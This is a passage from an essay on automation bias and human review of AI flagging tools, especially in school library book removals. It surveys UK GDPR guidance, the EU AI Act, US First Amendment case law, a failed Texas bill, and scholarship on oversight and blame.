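The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explained what it means by "meaningful" in draft guidance published in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and consider the information behind it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also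 keep a record of what the reviewer did.

If these criteria applied to books, the New Braunfels librarians would not have had enough authority to meet them. A technology director working from a list of titles would probably have had too little training and too little information about the books.

The ICO has already found employers whose reviewers don't meet the standard. Most of the employers it examined believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case study in which a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person made each one.

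This test depends on what the reviewer did, not why. Managers fail it if they reject applicants without looking at their applications, whether because they trust the score, have 400 applications to get through or never wanted those applicants. But a prejudiced manager who reads an application closely and then uses the red mark as an excuse to reject it would seem to pass.

### Flagged students and removed books

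Suppose a school in England scans students' files, as the Lawrence district did, and the software quarantines an essay about the writer's own depression. No one at the school has read it yet, so no human has been involved in the quarantine. Whether the decision is significant depends on its consequences. Losing an essay for an hour probably isn't significant, but losing an art portfolio for four months could be, especially for a student applying to college. The ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people can have a significant effect on children.

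If the quarantine is significant, the school faces further restrictions because the essay contains health information. It would need either the student's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis that also meets a public-interest condition. The school could avoid these restrictions by having the software alert a counsellor, who would read the essay before deciding what to do.

A scanner that only searches for keywords might fall outside the rules altogether. Under the ICO's draft, a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A school could argue that its list of forbidden words is such a rule. Students would then have less protection from a keyword search than from software designed to consider context.

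None of this protects a library book, because a school that removes *Becoming* is making a decision about a book, not evaluating personal information about the students who wanted to borrow it. The book's author, Michelle Obama, is a person, but losing one school library's copy does not affect her the way losing a bank loan affects a borrower. This might change if software blocked books for certain students because of their borrowing history, since it would then be profiling the students.

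### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

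Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since Skitka's students who had been taught about it still followed about 43% of the wrong instructions. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than adding a second crew member, which made no difference in Skitka's cockpit study.

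Few of these duties apply to the tools that schools use to flag content. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the four that concern education:

- deciding on admissions or assigning students to schools
- evaluating what students have learned, if the result counts towards a final grade or qualification
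- assessing what level of education a student should receive
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include checking homework for plagiarism. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, it also does not cover watching corridors and cafeterias for bullying. A scanner like Gaggle, which looks for self-harm and violence in everyday schoolwork, would probably fall outside the list too, though EU privacy law would still apply to it. The list also leaves out removing library books, so Article 14 would not require a supplier to make the person approving the removal of flagged novels aware of automation bias.

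Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk simply by adding a human reviewer. Under the GDPR, however, adding a reviewer who really decides can take a decision outside Article 22.

However, the draft exempts some systems that only support a person's work. In one troubling example, someone supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The Commission would exempt that system because it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. But a person who already suspects a student may readily accept a report that confirms the suspicion, as some Dutch participants accepted predictions that fitted a stereotype. Staff at the Lowry Academy may also have worked in this order, choosing the books first and getting the AI's reasons afterwards.

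Even the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

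The same regulation weakened a duty that does apply to ordinary tools. Organisations using any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. For a European library that screens books with a chatbot, this duty might be the only part of the Act that concerns its reviewers, and a short training course might satisfy it.

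### *Pico* and the reviewer's motive

American constitutional law deals directly with library books. Like many disputes today, *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) began with a list of objectionable books. Members of the Island Trees school board in New York got the list at a conference held by a conservative parents' group, then found that their schools had 11 of the books. A committee of parents and staff recommended keeping five without restriction. The board returned only one without restriction, made another available with parental approval and removed the other nine.

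Students sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Justice William Brennan wrote that officials may not remove library books "simply because they dislike the ideas contained in those books". In his view, a removal was unconstitutional if the decisive reason was to deny students access to ideas, but officials could still remove a book for being "pervasively vulgar" or educationally unsuitable. A majority of the justices did not join this reasoning. Justice Byron White supplied the fifth vote to let the case go to trial, without deciding what the First Amendment required.

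Under Brennan's test, automation bias could be a defence, because the reason for an unchecked approval can decide the case. A superintendent who used a chatbot's flag as cover for removing a novel about a gay teenager would violate the First Amendment. One who sincerely believed a false flag and thought the novel was full of explicit sex might not, because the mistake would not come from disliking an idea.

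The humanities grants ruling weakens that defence but doesn't remove it. The judge treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own once officials had adopted them. However, those officials were looking for DEI, which the judge considered a viewpoint, whereas Mason City's administrators had asked only about sex acts. A court would also want to know why a superintendent believed the flag, particularly if a librarian had said it was wrong.

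Texas still uses Brennan's terms, and the state education agency applies them more strictly than many districts do. The Texas Education Agency's *Guidance Document for Senate Bill (SB) 13 Library Materials Policy* (2025) says that a reviewer would need to review the whole book to find it "pervasively vulgar", and that any finding on educational suitability must include reasons. A reviewer who followed this advice could not approve a flag for pervasive vulgarity based only on a title or a quoted passage. But the guidance is not binding, and it gives no similar instruction for "indecent content".

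### Llano County and government speech

In Texas, readers can no longer rely on Brennan's test in a federal free speech case. Officials in Llano County had removed 17 books from its public libraries, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan and a sex education book for children, and seven patrons sued. In *Little v. Llano County*, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against them 10–7 in May 2025. The majority held that the right to receive information does not let patrons challenge a library's removal of books. The judges reasoned that patrons could still buy the books or borrow them elsewhere, so the county had not stopped anyone from reading them.

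Seven of the ten judges in the majority also concluded that a library's choice of books is government speech. Their argument resembles Chief Justice Rehnquist's reasoning about internet filters, that libraries have always selected material. The dissenters thought the ruling would let officials remove books for political reasons. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the patrons' appeal, leaving the decision in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi without endorsing it.

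If a library's collection is the government's own speech, officials may remove a book because they dislike its ideas. A court hearing a free speech claim would then not need to find out whether the reviewer had read the book, trusted a chatbot or wanted the book removed from the start.

Not all courts elsewhere have agreed. The Eighth Circuit rejected the government speech argument in the Iowa litigation in 2024, but a panel later sided with the state, treating a school library as part of the curriculum. In Virginia, a federal judge ordered the Defense Department to return books to schools for military families.

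Even where the collection counts as government speech, and the government is free to choose its own message, the constitutional ban on racial or religious discrimination still applies. A district that told its software to flag every book with a Black author could face an equal protection claim. Such a claim would be harder to win over a biased chatbot that nobody had told to discriminate, because plaintiffs usually have to prove that officials meant to treat people differently.

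State law can also limit officials' authority. In Texas, library standards must forbid removing a book solely for its ideas, and the elected board must vote on formal challenges. A family might argue in a lawsuit that staff ignored those rules, but they would first have to show that state law allowed them to sue. They would also have to know about the removal, which is difficult when the district records it as routine weeding.

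Booksellers used their own rights to defeat the Texas law that would have made them rate books for sexual content. Librarians may have claims as employees. Suzette Baker, who ran one of Llano County's library branches, said the county fired her in 2022 for refusing to remove books. She sued, and the county settled for $225,000 in 2025. The settlement set no precedent, but a reviewer is more likely to reject a wrong flag if they won't be fired for it.

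### A Texas bill that required a human check

Texas House Bill 4448, introduced by Representative Hickland in 2025, would have required public schools to submit every proposed library purchase to a state-approved company at least 90 days before buying it. The company's AI would have rated the material as "sexually explicit", "sexually relevant" or neither. Schools could not have bought sexually explicit material and would have needed a parent's consent to lend out sexually relevant material.

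The bill required someone working for the company, not the school, to verify the results within 20 business days of the AI's review. That person did not have to read the book or have worked in a library. Pearland's list of 1,400 titles would have meant checking 70 a day, or about seven minutes per title in an eight-hour day. The bill gave school librarians, who knew their students and often the books, no power to overrule an "explicit" rating.

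Hickland's bill had some safeguards that Texas districts lacked when they used AI on their own. The AI vendor could not have a financial interest in a bookseller, and it would have to show the school the passages behind a rating. Each quarter the state education agency would audit at least 5% of the submitted material. A vendor whose system fell below 95% accuracy would lose its approval.

A company could meet that threshold even though most of its flags were wrong if the agency measured accuracy across all submitted books and few of them were explicit, as in the hypothetical library of 20,000 books.

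Under the bill, a school that bought a book without an AI review, or bought one rated explicit, would face a fine of up to $10,000 per item, but no fine for rejecting an acceptable book. Parents could sue to make a school comply, but the bill gave readers and authors no way to appeal a wrong rating. The company had some reason to avoid false flags, because they would count against it in an audit.

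Letting school staff overrule the AI would not have solved this problem by itself. Suppose a revised bill allowed that, but still fined the school if the book turned out to be explicit. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the book is explicit, F the fine, and W the cost to the school of wrongly rejecting a good book. The expected cost of buying the book is p × F, and the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − p) × W. A reviewer who wanted to minimise costs would reject the book whenever:

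p > W ÷ (W + F)

If the fine is $10,000 and going without the book costs the school $50, a reviewer who minimizes expected cost would reject any book with more than about a 0.5% chance of being unacceptable, including one that was 99% likely to be acceptable. If wrongly rejecting a book cost the school nothing, any doubt would be enough reason to reject it. These rejections might look like automation bias in the records even if the reviewer didn't trust the AI at all. Training about automation bias would do little to change this reviewer's decisions, but protecting schools from fines for reasonable, documented decisions would help.

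The Texas Legislature ended its regular session in June 2025 without passing the bill. The education agency's guidance that August lists other sections of the same chapter of the education code, but not the one the bill would have added. The bill also depended on definitions from the earlier book-rating law, which a federal court had already blocked. A legislator could propose it again in the next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

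### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

A defender of House Bill 4448 could have pointed to the human verifier as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, warns against this kind of reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two problems with them.

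Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. Green also argues that officials who expect a reviewer to catch mistakes may adopt a tool too unreliable or controversial to use alone. Since reviewers can't reliably catch those mistakes, requiring review gives the tool legitimacy without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the software company pass responsibility for the tool's failures to frontline staff.

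He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Under this proposal, Texas would have had to test whether verifiers working at the pace the bill required could spot wrong ratings.

Green's first argument is strong for reviewers who have only a title and a few minutes, but the research doesn't show that oversight always fails. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, and Google's video reviewers made better decisions with a classifier that was wrong more often than right. Both groups had evidence they could check and the authority to disagree.

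In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues try to specify when a reviewer can succeed. The reviewer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, sufficient self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Intentions matter because an official who wants to remove books about gay teenagers could have the full text, plenty of time and complete authority, and still be a poor safeguard against an AI wrongly flagging those books.

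Public approval has a similar weakness. An elected board closed the libraries in New Braunfels, and elected trustees in Pearland turned to ChatGPT. Voters might well approve a flawed tool if it mostly flagged books they disliked. Green's demand for evidence would be more useful there than his public vote, because testing a tool on books known to have been wrongly flagged could reveal its errors even if it were popular.

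A requirement for human review can also be useful after something has gone wrong, because lawyers can question the reviewer. In the humanities grants case, they asked Justin Fox, who was under oath, which of ChatGPT's answers he had rejected, and he could not name one. They could not have asked this if he had been able to describe the process as fully automatic.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can be blamed for a failure even when they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

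One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Investigators initially put much of the blame on the operators, although the plant's design had made it hard for the operators to understand what was happening.

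Reviewers of flagged books can face the same problem. A flag may suggest that software has found a sex scene when it has only found the title on another district's list. If the district removes the book and parents complain, they will probably be angry at the librarian or principal, not the company that presented the flag.

Elish's idea doesn't fit every official who approves a bad flag. Emily had little control over the Lowry Academy's list and suffered most of the consequences. But Fox chose ChatGPT and wrote the question, so it is fair to hold him responsible for the answers. In that case, the government tried to shift the blame the other way, from its officials to the software. The Pentagon did something similar when it cited "the realities of AI tools" after removing web pages.

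Responsibility for a mistake should probably depend mainly on who could have prevented it. A vendor can say whether its software has processed the text, and a superintendent can give staff more time or drop the tool. A librarian can refuse to approve a wrong flag, but this only helps if the district respects the refusal.

### Enforcing awareness

Article 14 of the AI Act may be hard to enforce because the Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, while deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put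 a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many cases a school gives each reviewer or what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI.

It is also unclear how an inspector would prove a breach. The provider could point to its manual and to a notice telling users not to rely too heavily on the output. Skitka's experiment suggests such notices have little effect, since the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not reduce errors. But people can be aware of automation bias and still have it, and the Act requires only that the provider enable awareness.

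A low override rate would not prove a breach. A better test would be to mix known false flags into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer rejects. An inspector could also compare reviewers who had seen the provider's warnings with those who had not, or give the same reviewers more time and see whether they caught more mistakes. This would work well for a system that detects exam cheating, because an inspector can stage honest and dishonest tests. It would be harder with library books, because people would first have to agree on which flags were false.
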